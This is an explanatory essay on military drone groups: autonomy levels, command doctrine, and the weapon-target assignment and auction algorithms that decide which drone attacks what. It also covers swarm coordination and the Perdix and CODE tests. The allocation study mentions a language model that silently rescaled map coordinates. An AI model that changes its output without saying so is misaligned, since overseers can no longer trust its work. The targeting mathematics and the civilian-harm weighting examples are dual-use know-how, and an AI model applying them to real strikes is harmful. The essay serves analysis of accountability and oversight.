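# Mission-level autonomy over groups of drones and the question of command authority

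## From one drone to a group: who decides what

A drone is a vehicle with nobody aboard. Most military drones are aircraft, but some are boats or ground vehicles. Usually each drone has at least one human who steers it by radio or plots its route, and watches the video it sends back. With some newer software, a human instead gives one order for a whole group, and a program called a *group controller* turns it into jobs for individual drones. For example, one drone watches the road, another relays the radio signal, and two attack the second truck. The group controller may run on one computer or be distributed across the drones. The human who gives the group its orders and supervises it is the *operator*.

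Directing drones in groups is attractive partly because it could require fewer people. According to the RUSI commentary *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), the British Army has only several hundred trained tactical drone operators, and each operator in Ukraine depends on drivers and on specialists in communications, bomb assembly and electronic warfare. Those numbers matter less if one person can direct dozens of drones. RUSI, a British defence institute, describes present technology as one operator with many platforms. In a *swarm* in the strict sense, the drones also exchange information and adjust to one another. A hundred drones that merely take off together are not a swarm, and neither is a light show, where programmers fix every movement beforehand.

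Saying that software "decides" something means only that its output settles the matter without a human choosing, not that the software thinks or intends anything. Programs differ enormously in which matters their output settles.

### Four levels of decision

People use the word "autonomous" both for a drone that holds its height in a gust and for a program that picks which lorries to destroy. The lowest level, *platform autonomy*, is the ability of one vehicle to move, navigate and avoid obstacles by itself. A drone that maps a wheat field has it. The decision at this level is how to get from one place to another, and it affects only the vehicle and anything it might hit.

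*Engagement autonomy* is the ability of a single weapon, once activated, to select and attack a target with no further human action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon system in roughly the same way, and notes that militaries have had such weapons for decades, for example missiles that home in on radar transmitters. In a newer variety, autonomy takes over only at the end of the attack, as with the "last mile" modules Ukrainian firms sell to guide a drone onto its target after jamming has cut the radio link. In the cases Wood and colleagues describe, humans have usually decided a good deal before launch, and the weapon makes the final selection within those limits.

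With *mission-level autonomy*, a group controller turns a human order into tasks for many drones and changes those tasks as events unfold. Wood and colleagues use a similar phrase, "full mission autonomy", for a system that receives a broad goal and then makes and carries out its own plan of attack. Their examples are mostly single aircraft, and they treat swarms separately. Group control is worth treating as its own level because it involves decisions that don't arise with a single drone, such as which drones to send into fire and which to keep back.

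The top level is command of a force. The person in command decides what the force is for, how much of it may be lost and when to call off the mission, and is accountable for the result.

In practice, a system can have autonomy at one of these levels without having it at another. A group controller that only assigns unarmed camera drones has mission-level autonomy but no engagement autonomy. A homing missile has engagement autonomy but no mission-level autonomy. A group can also use software to divide up the targets and then wait for a human to approve each shot. So if we know only that a human approves the shots, we know little about who or what chose the target or the drone.

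### The autonomy stack

Engineers build these systems in layers, together called an *autonomy stack*. Each layer works at a coarser level of detail than the one below it.

Flight control is the lowest layer. The autopilot is firmware on a small circuit board that keeps the aircraft stable by making corrections hundreds of times a second. It also carries out simple instructions such as "take off" or "fly to this coordinate", but nothing in this layer represents an enemy or a bridge. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes software that lets language models fly drones, and shows how standard this layer has become. Two open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, together run on millions of vehicles. Both use the same message format, MAVLink, to receive instructions and send back the aircraft's position, attitude,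 battery level and flight mode.

Perception comes next, turning camera images and other sensor readings into objects with labels and positions, such as a truck 300 metres away, heading north. Everything above perception depends on those labels. If it labels a bus as a troop carrier, even a group controller that works perfectly will send an armed drone to the bus.

The group controller matches a list of drones to a list of jobs, and updates the matches when something changes. It works over seconds or longer. One recent design, *LAEI* (2026), clearly separates this layer from the drones' onboard control. Each drone handles its own perception, obstacle avoidance and choice of immediate action. A separate "mission-level supervisor" never steers the drones, but reassigns targets, adjusts the settings of the onboard software and helps the group recover from failures.

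A group controller may create tasks as well as divide them up. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue design in which some tasks come from the operator and the swarm generates others from what it finds. The operator's tasks have guaranteed priority so that self-generated ones cannot crowd them out. In an armed group, the controller could add a target in the same way.

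The top layer is the operator's screen, which shows a map, the state of each drone, alerts, and perhaps a button to approve or forbid actions. *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation* (2025) describes a concept for disaster response in which the operator assigns broad objectives and receives reports. A language model interprets the objectives, makes recommendations to the operator, and selects how the swarm organises itself, for instance with one central controller or with a hierarchy. The human in the paper's diagram is the "primary decision-maker", but decides from what the lower layers put on the screen, and some fairly large choices are made in those layers.

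The lower layers do not need constant input from the upper ones. Ramos Silva and Burke kept the mission state on a server instead of in the program giving the instructions, and a scripted 37.8-minute mission survived a four-minute disconnection. This is good engineering for a survey flight, but it means that an armed group would carry on with its mission if the operator went silent, unless someone had designed it to stop.

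### Command, control and delegation

Engineers use "command" much more loosely than soldiers do. In MAVLink, "take off" is a command. The search-and-rescue design calls one piece of software a "command center" and gives each working group of drones its own software "commander". Ramos Silva and Burke call the language model an "untrusted commander" and have a separate server check each of its instructions before it reaches the aircraft.

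NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) describes command as "an intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that combines authority with personal responsibility and accountability. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) defines it as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. That authority is given to an individual, never to an institution or a group. In return, the commander is accountable for whatever happens while they are in command, whether or not they knew of it, contributed to it or were at fault.

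The Australian manual illustrates this with an American case. A 2017 US raid in Yemen resulted in the death of a serviceman, the loss of an aircraft, and between four and twelve civilian casualties. General Joseph Votel, who commanded US forces in the region, told a Senate committee that he was responsible for the mission and accepted responsibility for the losses. Authority and responsibility go together, and the Australian Defence Force doubts that responsibility can exist at all without authority and accountability.

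NATO defines *control* as authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, together with responsibility for implementing orders. In ordinary words, it is the day-to-day direction of forces within what command has decided. The US Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) treats control strictly as an authority, which one commander passes to another. It calls the activity of directing forces in a fight *battle management*, which means directing weapons, sensors and support within the risk that the commander has accepted. On that usage, most of what a group controller does looks like battle management rather than control.

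Even among humans, the person who decides which aircraft does what is not necessarily in command. According to the same publication, Air Force pilots who lead large missions have the title "mission commander" but no command responsibility over the units they lead. They plan and run the mission, often with several types of aircraft, on behalf of a superior who gives them latitude to build the tasks and carry them out.

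That superior has handed a decision to a subordinate within stated limits, which is called *delegation*. Under NATO's conditions, a commander cannot delegate more authority than they received, may change the terms later, and should identify which decisions they are keeping. The Australian Defence Force adds the most important condition, that the person who delegates stays accountable. Both assume the subordinate is human. The term can also apply to machines, but only the human who delegates can then answer for the result.

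The definitions reserve command for humans, so software cannot command. But they leave open which decisions a commander can hand to software and still actually be in command. A specific case can help answer that question.

### Eight drones and a bridge

An operator has eight drones. Two carry cameras, four are armed, one is a jammer that blocks enemy radio signals, and one is a relay that passes the group's radio traffic to the operator. A superior has ordered the operator to stop military vehicles from using a bridge between 04:00 and 06:00, inside an area marked on the map.

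As orders go this is a respectable one. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces a long tradition, Prussian in origin, in which a commander fixes the goal, the resources and the time frame and leaves the subordinate free to work out the rest. The Army's field regulations of 1905 already advised officers to stress the object and leave open the means, at least where the situation might change before the order arrived. The bridge order has a goal, eight drones, two hours and a boundary. It still leaves all of this open:

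- When to launch, and whether to send all eight at once or stagger them so that the batteries last until 06:00.
- Where the two cameras look: one at each end of the bridge, or both on the likelier approach.
- Where to put the relay, which hears better from high up and is easier to shoot down there.
- When to switch on the jammer, since jamming may warn the enemy and may also interfere with the group's own radios.
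- What counts as a military vehicle. A tank is easy. A pickup with two soldiers in the back is harder, and so is an army ambulance.
- How certain the identification must be, and whether to spend time on a second look.
- What counts as using the bridge: being on it, driving towards it, or waiting in a queue 400 metres short of it.
- What "stop" means. Destroying every vehicle would do it, but so might disabling the first one so that it blocks the road, or hitting the bridge itself.
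- Which vehicle to attack first.
- Which armed drone to send, and whether to send one or two.
- Which drone to risk, if somebody has to fly low to see under the trees.
- Whether to keep one armed drone back, and for what.
- What to do when civilians are close by: wait, choose another angle, or let the vehicle cross.
- How to reshuffle the jobs after a loss, particularly the loss of a camera or the relay.
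- Whether to leave the bridge for something better, such as an air-defence vehicle parked inside the marked area that shows no sign of crossing.
- What to do if the link to the operator fails.
- Which of these questions to send back to the operator, and how long to wait for an answer.
- When to stop: at 06:00 exactly, with a truck halfway over; or earlier, because the drones are nearly spent or the enemy has given up on the bridge.

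Some of these decisions are mostly a matter of geometry. Two competent officers would put the relay in much the same place, and a computer would probably find a better one. Others depend on what someone thinks is worth losing, and have no correct answer beyond that. The Australian Defence Force leaves that kind of judgement to the commander, who has to decide how much risk to accept and whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it on or end the mission. Its rule of thumb for operations ranks the mission above personnel and personnel above resources. Drones are resources and so rank last, but if the operator sacrifices the relay at 04:20, the other seven drones may be lost too. The rule also doesn't help the commander decide how much risk to accept for the people in the queue.

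Software settles such questions too, usually through a number that a programmer has chosen. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulated teams of aircraft, where the human specifies goals, courses and constraints and the software does the rest. In one test, a run counted as a success if at least half of the aircraft reached the objective area. Choosing half was a judgement about acceptable losses. In another test, a further stage of training raised the success rate from 56% to 70%, but the share of runs with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. Grosvenor and colleagues explain that this could happen because their controller treated keeping the aircraft apart as one aim to weigh against others, not as a hard limit. It seems that nobody decided to accept nearly twice as many runs with collisions in exchange for more successes, and that the trade resulted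 from how the controller weighted its aims.

A human staff can drift in the same way. The Australian Defence Force warns that a series of separate decisions on seemingly unrelated matters can change the level of risk without the commander noticing, and it relies on subordinates to speak up when this happens. A group controller that reassigns eight drones every few seconds makes a very long series of such decisions, and it will alert the commander only under conditions that someone specified in advance.

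In real systems, the operator makes some of the decisions on the list and software makes the rest. Making all of them would mean trying to fly eight drones by hand, and making none would mean passing on the order and then watching. The division depends partly on engineering and partly on what a commander may properly delegate. Which of these open decisions amount to command when software makes them?

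## How software divides tasks and targets among drones

Roboticists call the problem of deciding which robot should do which job *multi-robot task allocation*. Before a group controller can solve it, someone has to express the problem as numbers. Most methods score every pairing of robot and job, then search for the set of pairings with the highest total.

### Matching drones to jobs

*A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) calls this score *utility*. It is the expected quality of the work minus the expected cost in resources such as battery power, or zero if the robot can't do the job or the cost exceeds the quality. In one of the paper's examples, one robot does a job with quality 20 at cost 10 and another does it with quality 15 at cost 5, so both score 10. In a military group, the first might be an accurate drone that the enemy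 will probably shoot down, and the second a less accurate one that will probably come back. A commander might care a great deal which of them goes, but the program treats them as equal because someone has already put accuracy and survival on the same scale.

Gerkey and Matarić classify allocation problems by whether a robot can do several jobs at once, whether a job can need several robots, and whether the program assigns jobs only for the present or schedules them ahead. The easiest of the eight combinations has one job per robot, one robot per job and no planning ahead. Even then, there are 40,320 ways to match eight drones to eight jobs. The Hungarian method, from 1955, finds the best match without checking them all, in a time that grows roughly with the cube of the group's size. Gerkey and Matarić ran it on a 700-megahertz processor, slow even for 2004, and it matched 300 robots to 300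 jobs in under a second.

The bridge mission is harder on all three counts. A camera drone might also relay radio traffic, two armed drones might have to attack the same truck, and the batteries have to last until 06:00. Planning ahead and allowing teams each make the problem *NP-hard*, which in practice means that no known method always finds the best answer quickly as the problem grows. There are 4,140 ways to divide eight drones into teams and about 52 trillion ways to divide twenty, and the program would still have to assign tasks to each team.

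Engineers therefore often accept approximate answers. The simplest method is *greedy*. It takes the highest-scoring pairing of a drone and a job, removes both from the list, and repeats. In the simple matching problem, the greedy total is always at least half of the best possible one, and Gerkey and Matarić mention anecdotal evidence that it usually comes much closer. If jobs arrive one at a time and the program can't reassign a busy drone, the greedy method guarantees only a third of the best total, and no other method can guarantee more.

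All this assumes that each job is independent of the others. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* (Korsah, Stentz and Dias, 2013) extends the classification to jobs whose scores and constraints depend on one another, as nearly all of them do at the bridge. An attack is worth more if the jammer has already silenced the enemy's radios, and the best place for the relay depends on where the other seven drones are. Since the order doesn't define "stop", the controller may also have to choose the jobs before it can divide them among the drones.

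### The weapon-target assignment problem

Researchers have studied the armed version of the problem since the 1950s. In *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (2003), Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues give a formula which, for individual drones, comes to this:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that drone $i$ destroys that target if sent against it. The variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if drone $i$ attacks target $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and each drone may attack at most one target. The product is the probability that a target survives every drone sent against it. Multiplying this probability by the target's value and summing over all targets gives the enemy value expected to remain after the attack.

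The product is correct only if the drones succeed or fail independently. If a camouflage net that fools one drone would also fool the next, the second drone adds less than the formula implies, and the controller will tend to send too many drones to the same place.

Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is *NP-complete*, one of a large family of problems for which no known method is fast on every large case. With 20 drones and 20 targets, there are about 10<sup>26</sup> ways to assign every drone a target. Ahuja and colleagues' most dependable exact method took 51 seconds for 40 weapons and 40 targets, but about 16 hours for 80 and 80. Solution time depends on more than size. With 80 weapons and 160 targets, another of their methods took less than a tenth of a second, probably because with so many targets there is rarely reason to send two weapons to the same one, and the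 problem becomes simple matching again.

Despite the proof of difficulty, computers can in practice find optimal or near-optimal answers to large problems quickly. Ahuja and colleagues came within a thousandth of a percent of the best answer for 200 weapons and 200 targets in about a second. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) found exact answers in seconds to problems that had previously taken hours. Their method handles 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop.

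These results are for a single salvo against known targets. A series of attacks, in which the drones strike, check the result and strike again, is harder to plan. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which uses a language model as the planner, lists some of the reasons: targets move unpredictably, target choice and flight path affect each other, and there is little time.

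Still, for a single salvo, computation is no longer much of an obstacle to handing the decision to software. Setting the target values is harder. Ahuja and colleagues drew theirs at random between 25 and 100 because the real data are classified. That is fine for testing an algorithm, but in a war somebody has to decide, for example, that a radar is worth 90 and a fuel truck 30.

### Two drones and two targets

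Suppose a group has two identical armed drones left. Each has a 0.6 chance of destroying whatever it attacks, so a target survives an attack by one drone with probability 0.4 and by two drones with probability 0.16. Target one is worth 10.

The controller assigns drones to leave as little expected target value as possible. Suppose target one is worth 10, target two is worth 6, and each drone has a 0.4 chance of failing to destroy its target. Sending one drone to each target leaves 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.4 = 6.4, while sending both to target one leaves 10 × 0.16 + 6 = 7.6, so the controller splits the drones. If target two is worth only 2, splitting them leaves 4.8 and sending both to target one leaves 3.6, so both go to target one.

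The best target for the second drone changes when target two's value crosses 4. Sending the second drone against target one, which is worth 10, removes another 2.4 in value on average, because the target has a 0.4 chance of surviving the first drone and the second has a 0.6 chance of destroying it. Sending it against target two removes 0.6 times that target's value, which is also 2.4 when the value is 4. An analyst who lowers target two's value from 4.1 to 3.9 therefore moves the second drone from target two to target one.

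Suppose target two, again worth 6, stands beside some houses, and target one stands in an empty field. Attacking target two carries 0.5 units of expected civilian harm, and attacking target one carries none. The designers multiply the harm by a weight and add the result to the total that the controller minimises. Splitting the drones now scores 6.4 plus half the weight, and sending both to target one still scores 7.6. The controller therefore splits the drones if the weight is below 2.4 and sends both to target one if it is above 2.4. If a unit of harm is one civilian death, a weight of 2.4 makes a civilian's life worth about a quarter of target one.

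The controller also needs a penalty for losing a drone, because an attack drone is destroyed when it hits its target. With the houses left out, the second drone removes 3.6 from target two, so it stays at base if the designers set the penalty above 3.6. If they set it above 6, neither drone flies.

The values assigned to targets, the weight given to civilian harm and the penalty for losing a drone determine what the group attacks, how much danger to civilians it accepts and how many drones it will sacrifice. A commander would otherwise make these judgements, but with a group controller someone has fixed them beforehand. That person may have been the commander, an intelligence analyst or an engineer who needed a default setting.

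### Auctions and bundles

The formula defines the best assignment but not how to find it. When the controller is distributed across the drones, they often find it by holding an auction over the radio.

In the kind of auction that Gerkey and Matarić describe, every job has a price, a number that reflects how much the other drones would lose if one drone took the job. Each drone's software picks the job whose score exceeds its price by the most. When two drones pick the same job, its price rises until one of them does better with another job. The auction ends when no two drones pick the same job. In the simple matching problem, the result is the best possible assignment.

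Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, adapted the idea to drones that do several jobs in sequence. In their *consensus-based bundle algorithm*, the drones repeat two steps:

1. Each drone builds a list of jobs, its *bundle*. It keeps adding the job that would raise the bundle's total score the most, as long as the increase beats the highest bid it has received for that job. The increase becomes its own bid.
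2. Neighbouring drones exchange their records of the highest bid for each job and which drone made it. A drone that has been outbid drops the job, along with every job it added afterwards, because it calculated those later scores on the assumption that it would do the earlier job.

The bidding stops when nothing changes any more. For example, the two camera drones at the bridge, A and B, have to divide the jobs of watching its north and south ends. Drone A scores 8 for the north end and 7 for the south, but only 4 for the south if it has already used battery on the north. Drone B scores 9 for the north end and 3 for the south, or 2 for the south after the north. Both drones choose the north end first and then add the south. When they exchange bids, B's 9 beats A's 8 for the north, and A's 4 beats B's 2 for the south. B drops the south end. A has to drop both, because its bid of 4 assumed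 it would go to the north end first. A then builds a new bundle and bids 7 for the south end alone, which B can't beat. B watches the north end and A the south, for a total of 16, the highest possible.

Choi and colleagues proved that the process always ends without two drones holding the same job, and that the total score is at least half of the best possible. Both results require scores to have *diminishing gains*, which means that adding a job to a bundle never makes another job worth more. The guarantee of half also requires the drones to score jobs using the same information. If they disagree about where a truck is, they can still agree on which drone goes after it, but the assignment may be poor.

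Even when the conditions hold, the algorithm can lose up to half of the best possible score. Suppose each camera drone can do only one job. Drone A scores 10 for the north end and 9 for the south, while drone B scores 9 for the north and 0 for the south, perhaps because trees block its view. The algorithm gives A the north end and leaves B with nothing useful to do, for a total of 10. Sending A south and B north would have scored 18.

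The condition of diminishing gains suits the weapon-target problem quite well, since a second drone sent to the same target adds less than the first. Other jobs are worth more when done together. Watching one end of a bridge shows that vehicles are arriving, while watching both also shows how many got across. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) deals with this problem in satellites. Its scores break the condition, so it adjusts, or "warps", the bids until the algorithm works properly again. A warped bid may no longer equal the value originally given to the observation.

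The algorithm also needs a lot of radio traffic. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) still calls it a cornerstone of the field, but identifies its messages as a potential bottleneck in large groups or where radio capacity is limited. Jamming would make the bottleneck worse. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) presents an algorithm for assigning weapons to targets in groups of armed drones, designed to require less communication.

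### An allocation study from 2026

A simpler method can be enough when the drones are not under fire. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot et al., 2026) simulated unarmed drones looking for fires, road collisions and oil spills. The operator typed one sentence, for example that one of the houses might be on fire. A language model then marked up to 15 places on an old aerial map, and a fixed routine divided them among one to five drones. The routine starts with the most distant place and assigns each place to the drone whose round trip would be shortest with that place added. This keeps the longest trip short, which matters because the mission ends only when the last drone lands.

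The drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. Average flight time fell from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 with five, and roughly followed the formula 332 + 174/*N* seconds for *N* drones. The 332 seconds are mostly the flight out and back, which every drone has to make. Even an unlimited number of drones would therefore be only about 1.5 times as fast as one, and adding a second drone gives half of the possible time saving.

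None of the 11 failures came from the way the routine divided the places. In five, the language model had marked no place near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident, but the image software didn't report it. In an early prototype, the language model wrote the allocation code, and one model changed the scale of the map coordinates without indicating the change, which shifted every route. Sautenkov and colleagues then replaced the generated code with the fixed routine.

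The simulation left out wind, batteries and obstacles, so the flight times are optimistic. But as one would expect after the progress on weapon-target assignment, the errors came from the list of places and the reading of the images rather than the division of work. The routine also builds in the judgement that every place is equally important, so a farmhouse with a family inside gets the same priority as an empty barn.

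### Are fixed weights easier to inspect?

Someone who favours group controllers could argue that fixed numbers improve on human judgement. A commander or a lawyer can read a harm weight in a file before the mission, check what a higher value would change, and run the same situation again afterwards. They can't do any of this with an officer, who may value a civilian's life differently at 04:00 and at 05:30 without noticing. In the example with two drones, a few lines of algebra showed exactly where the decision changes.

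The same example also shows that a weight may reveal little about behaviour. With the harm weight set at 5, well above the switching point of 2.4, the controller sends both drones to target one while both targets are intact, and leaves target two, beside the houses, alone. If the first drone destroys target one while the second is still in the air, attacking target two scores 6 × 0.4 for the target plus 0.5 × 5 for the harm, or 4.9. Holding back scores 6. The controller prefers the lower score, so it sends the second drone to target two.

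The weight and the danger to the people in the houses are the same as before, but the drone now has nothing better to attack. The controller would therefore attack at any weight below 7.2. A lawyer who had read the 5 in the file, and perhaps seen the controller spare the houses in a test, would have been badly misled. With eight drones and dozens of targets, the interactions are much harder to follow. The extra collisions among Grosvenor and colleagues' simulated aircraft came from an unplanned trade-off of this kind.

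A hard limit is easier to understand. Ahuja and colleagues note that planners can add limits to the formula, such as a maximum number of weapons per target. Designers could similarly forbid any attack whose expected harm exceeds a fixed ceiling, which would not change when another target disappeared.

A weight and a ceiling both depend on the estimate of harm. At a weight of 2, the estimated 0.5 units of harm beside target two add a penalty of 1.0 to the score of splitting the drones. Splitting is better by 1.2 before the penalty, so the attack goes ahead. If the true harm were 0.7 units, the penalty would be 1.4 and the controller should have dropped the attack. An inspector who checked only the weight would miss the error in the estimate.

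Some judgements are built into the assignment method instead of being set as weights. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulates drones chasing targets that scatter in all directions. Its auction ranks the most distant target first and gives it the nearest drone. This suits the aim of reaching every target soon, but it treats the most distant target as the most urgent. In *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026), the program earns a reward for assigning a defender to each attacking drone, and a smaller reward for each extra defender on the same attacker. The more slowly those rewards shrink, the more the program favours assigning extra defenders to the highest-valued threats, at the risk of leaving others uncovered.

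Omissions are probably the hardest thing to inspect, because a reviewer can question a number that seems too low but may not notice that one is missing. Gerkey and Matarić warn that leaving factors out of the utility calculation can have "detrimental, if not catastrophic" effects. If nobody has entered a harm estimate for a school, the formula scores the school as if it were empty land.

Software can also leave the trade-off open. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) treats surviving targets and weapons used as separate aims, with no set rate for converting one into the other. In the two-drone example without the houses, such a program could offer three options: use no drones and leave 16, use one and leave 10, or use two and leave 6.4. A human could then choose, but the same paper describes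 weapon-target assignment as typically needing an answer within a few seconds, which leaves very little time to think.

The argument for fixed weights is therefore strongest when people inspect the controller's behaviour as well as its settings. Before a mission, engineers could run the controller through thousands of simulated situations and show the commander where its choices change. In the example, the commander would learn that the houses are safe only while target one is standing, and could ask for a ceiling instead. Such testing is routine engineering and is easier with software than with a human subordinate, but it takes time and covers only the situations that somebody thought to simulate.

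## One controller or many: central and decentralized groups

A group controller can run on one computer or on every drone. This choice determines what an enemy has to destroy to stop the group and what the group's own operator has to reach to call off the mission.

### What counts as a swarm

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) adds a shared objective to the requirement that a swarm's drones exchange information and adjust to one another. The paper distinguishes swarms from "drones en masse", where humans coordinate all the drones, either live or through a program written beforehand. A practical test is whether something that happens to one drone changes what another does for the mission. For example, one drone might take over the job of another that an enemy has shot down. Dodging a neighbour to avoid a collision doesn't count.

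Iran's launch of more than 100 drones at Israel in June 2025 fails this test. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that crews load a Shahed drone's route before launch, and that these drones couldn't change course in response to events. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, earlier that month, also fails. Remote pilots flew 117 quadcopters at Russian bombers, and onboard software took over when the signal failed, which is engagement autonomy, but each drone attacked on its own. By contrast, four bombs that the US Air Force tested in 2021 pass because they communicated after release to settle which bomb would hit which target.

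The fact that one operator controls several drones doesn't show whether they form a swarm, because the operator may be giving each drone a separate route. The number of drones doesn't show this either, since sources disagree on the minimum. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, puts it at three, while experts cited in *Swarm Robotics* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, put it anywhere from two to 40.

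Observers can easily misjudge how a group of drones is controlled. Kallenborn cites the drone show at the 2018 Winter Olympics as an example of what swarms can do, but according to UNIDIR, an external computer commanded each of the 1,218 drones, so the show doesn't meet Kallenborn's own definition of a swarm. *Defining the Swarm* (2022), from the NATO-linked air power centre JAPCC, accepts that an observer can't tell how a group coordinates and proposes defining swarms by their visible behaviour alone. That definition suits a gunner who has to shoot the drones down, but doesn't help anyone who wants to know where the decisions came from.

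Bates and Quick (2025) are much stricter in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*. They exclude any group with a central controller or designated leader, and conclude that no true swarm exists. Bates runs a company that sells software for leaderless systems, so their view warrants some caution. A group with a leader can still pass the test above, so it seems better to treat leadership as a separate matter.

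### Four ways to coordinate

Paul Scharre's report *The Coming Swarm* (2014), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes four ways of coordinating a swarm. His *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) orders them from most to least centralized.

Under **central control**, every drone reports to one planner, on the ground or aboard one of the drones, which gives each drone its task. At the bridge, the planner would choose both the truck and the drone that attacks it. This can produce a good plan quickly, but it takes a lot of radio capacity. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* argues that central control also conflicts with US Air Force doctrine, because the drones need a constant stream of specific orders instead of a mission.

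A drone that loses contact with the planner has only its last task and its autopilot's fallback behavior. If the planner fails, another drone with the necessary equipment can take over, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. But a drone can't easily tell whether the planner was destroyed or the link was broken, so a group that splits in two may end up with two planners. Every task passes through the planner before it reaches a drone, so the operator can step in there.

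Under **hierarchical control**, squad leaders each direct a few drones and take orders from a controller above them. At the bridge, one camera drone might lead two armed drones at the north end, and the other might lead two at the south end. If the link to the top controller fails, each squad can carry on under its own leader. The operator can intervene through the top controller or with a single squad, for instance by pulling back the northern drones and leaving the southern ones in place. UNIDIR notes that orders take longer to pass down as the group grows.

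**Consensus.** The drones exchange messages to vote or hold auctions like the ones described earlier, so no single drone makes the decision. Scharre recommends this where radio capacity is low, although bidding in a large group can strain the links. When links fail, the group may split into fragments that reach separate agreements, and two fragments may each send a drone after the same truck. An operator can change the goal or the scores the drones bid with, but the change has to reach every drone still bidding.

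In **emergent coordination**, each drone reacts to its neighbours, as fish in a school do, or to changes that others have made in the surroundings, as termites do when they build. The drones don't negotiate, and they can watch one another with cameras, so jamming their radios doesn't stop them from coordinating. The operator controls them mainly by choosing their rules before launch. Scharre suggests that a human could also steer such a swarm with simulated "pheromones" that make targets attractive and threats repellent. Changing these in flight requires a working link to the operator, though, and jamming could cut that link while the drones went on coordinating.

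### Flocking rules and emergent behaviour

In 1987 the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds described simulated birds that followed three rules: stay close to the others, don't bump into them, and fly at roughly their speed. A thousand such birds on a screen look like a flock, though none of the rules describes one. Behaviour that arises from interactions like these, without anyone programming it directly, is called *emergent*.

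A drone flying alone has no neighbours to stay close to, avoid or match, so a test of one drone never exercises the three rules that produce the flock.

Errors can grow in the same way. Suppose that each of eight armed drones, tested alone, mistakes a certain bus for a troop carrier 1% of the time, and that in a group each also turns towards whatever a neighbour turns towards. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one drone makes the mistake is 1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup>, or about 8%, and the others then follow it. The group goes wrong at nearly eight times the rate measured in individual tests, and all eight drones head for the bus instead of one.

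UNIDIR found experts divided over whether emergent behaviour is inherently unpredictable. Some think designers can foresee at least simple patterns. But there seemed to be no general method for predicting a group's behaviour from the rules its members follow.

The simulations by Clark and colleagues show that intuition can be badly wrong. In one battle, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with the same weapons, flight characteristics and rules for staying together. The only difference was that the attackers steered around the defenders, while the defenders flew straight for the middle of the attacking swarm. The attackers destroyed every defender and the site they were guarding.

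Across many more runs, the number of defenders needed rose at least tenfold once their weapons' range fell below a threshold. Nothing in the weapon model changes abruptly at that range. Clark and colleagues think the threshold probably has to do with how widely the attackers steer around the defenders, so a test of the weapon alone would not have revealed it. Their exact numbers apply only to these simulated fights, and nobody has yet checked them against real drones.

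### Perdix and CODE

The best-known test of a decentralized group took place at China Lake, California, in October 2016. Three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones, each weighing 290 grams and with a wingspan of about 30 centimetres. According to the Department of Defense, the drones made decisions collectively, adapted their formation and showed "self-healing", adjusting when drones joined or dropped out. Every drone communicated with every other, and the group had no leader.

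The drones had limited freedom. The *Perdix Fact Sheet* from the Strategic Capabilities Office, the Pentagon office behind the test, compares the operator to a sports coach who calls "plays", such as surveying a field. The drones work out how to run the play but can't change it, which is supposed to keep the swarm predictable. UNIDIR adds that the Air Force first asked for a flight plan for each drone. Since the drones chose their own paths in flight, planners had to give them a box of airspace instead.

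The Perdix test showed that a leaderless group of 103 drones could fly together. The official accounts don't describe how the group would cope with jamming or make decisions about weapons, and they give no failure rates.

CODE, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, dealt more directly with lost links. According to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), the programme aimed to have several aircraft find and engage targets under one human mission commander. Until then, each aircraft needed at least one operator, and an aircraft that lost contact reverted to its last programmed mission.

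DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. Testers denied them communications and satellite navigation for long periods. The aircraft began under human supervision. When the links failed, they followed the intent of the mission plan without live human direction, engaging planned and unexpected targets behind simulated air defences.

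DARPA (2019) describes a final demonstration in February 2019, in which six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones made four runs against virtual targets. The real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the software was meant for. DARPA reported success but did not report how many targets the group missed or wrongly attacked.

CODE matters more than Perdix for the question of command. While the communications link was working, CODE's software recommended actions and a human approved them, rejected them or asked for more information. If the link was down, any human approval for an attack on an unexpected target would have had to come beforehand, as part of the mission plan.

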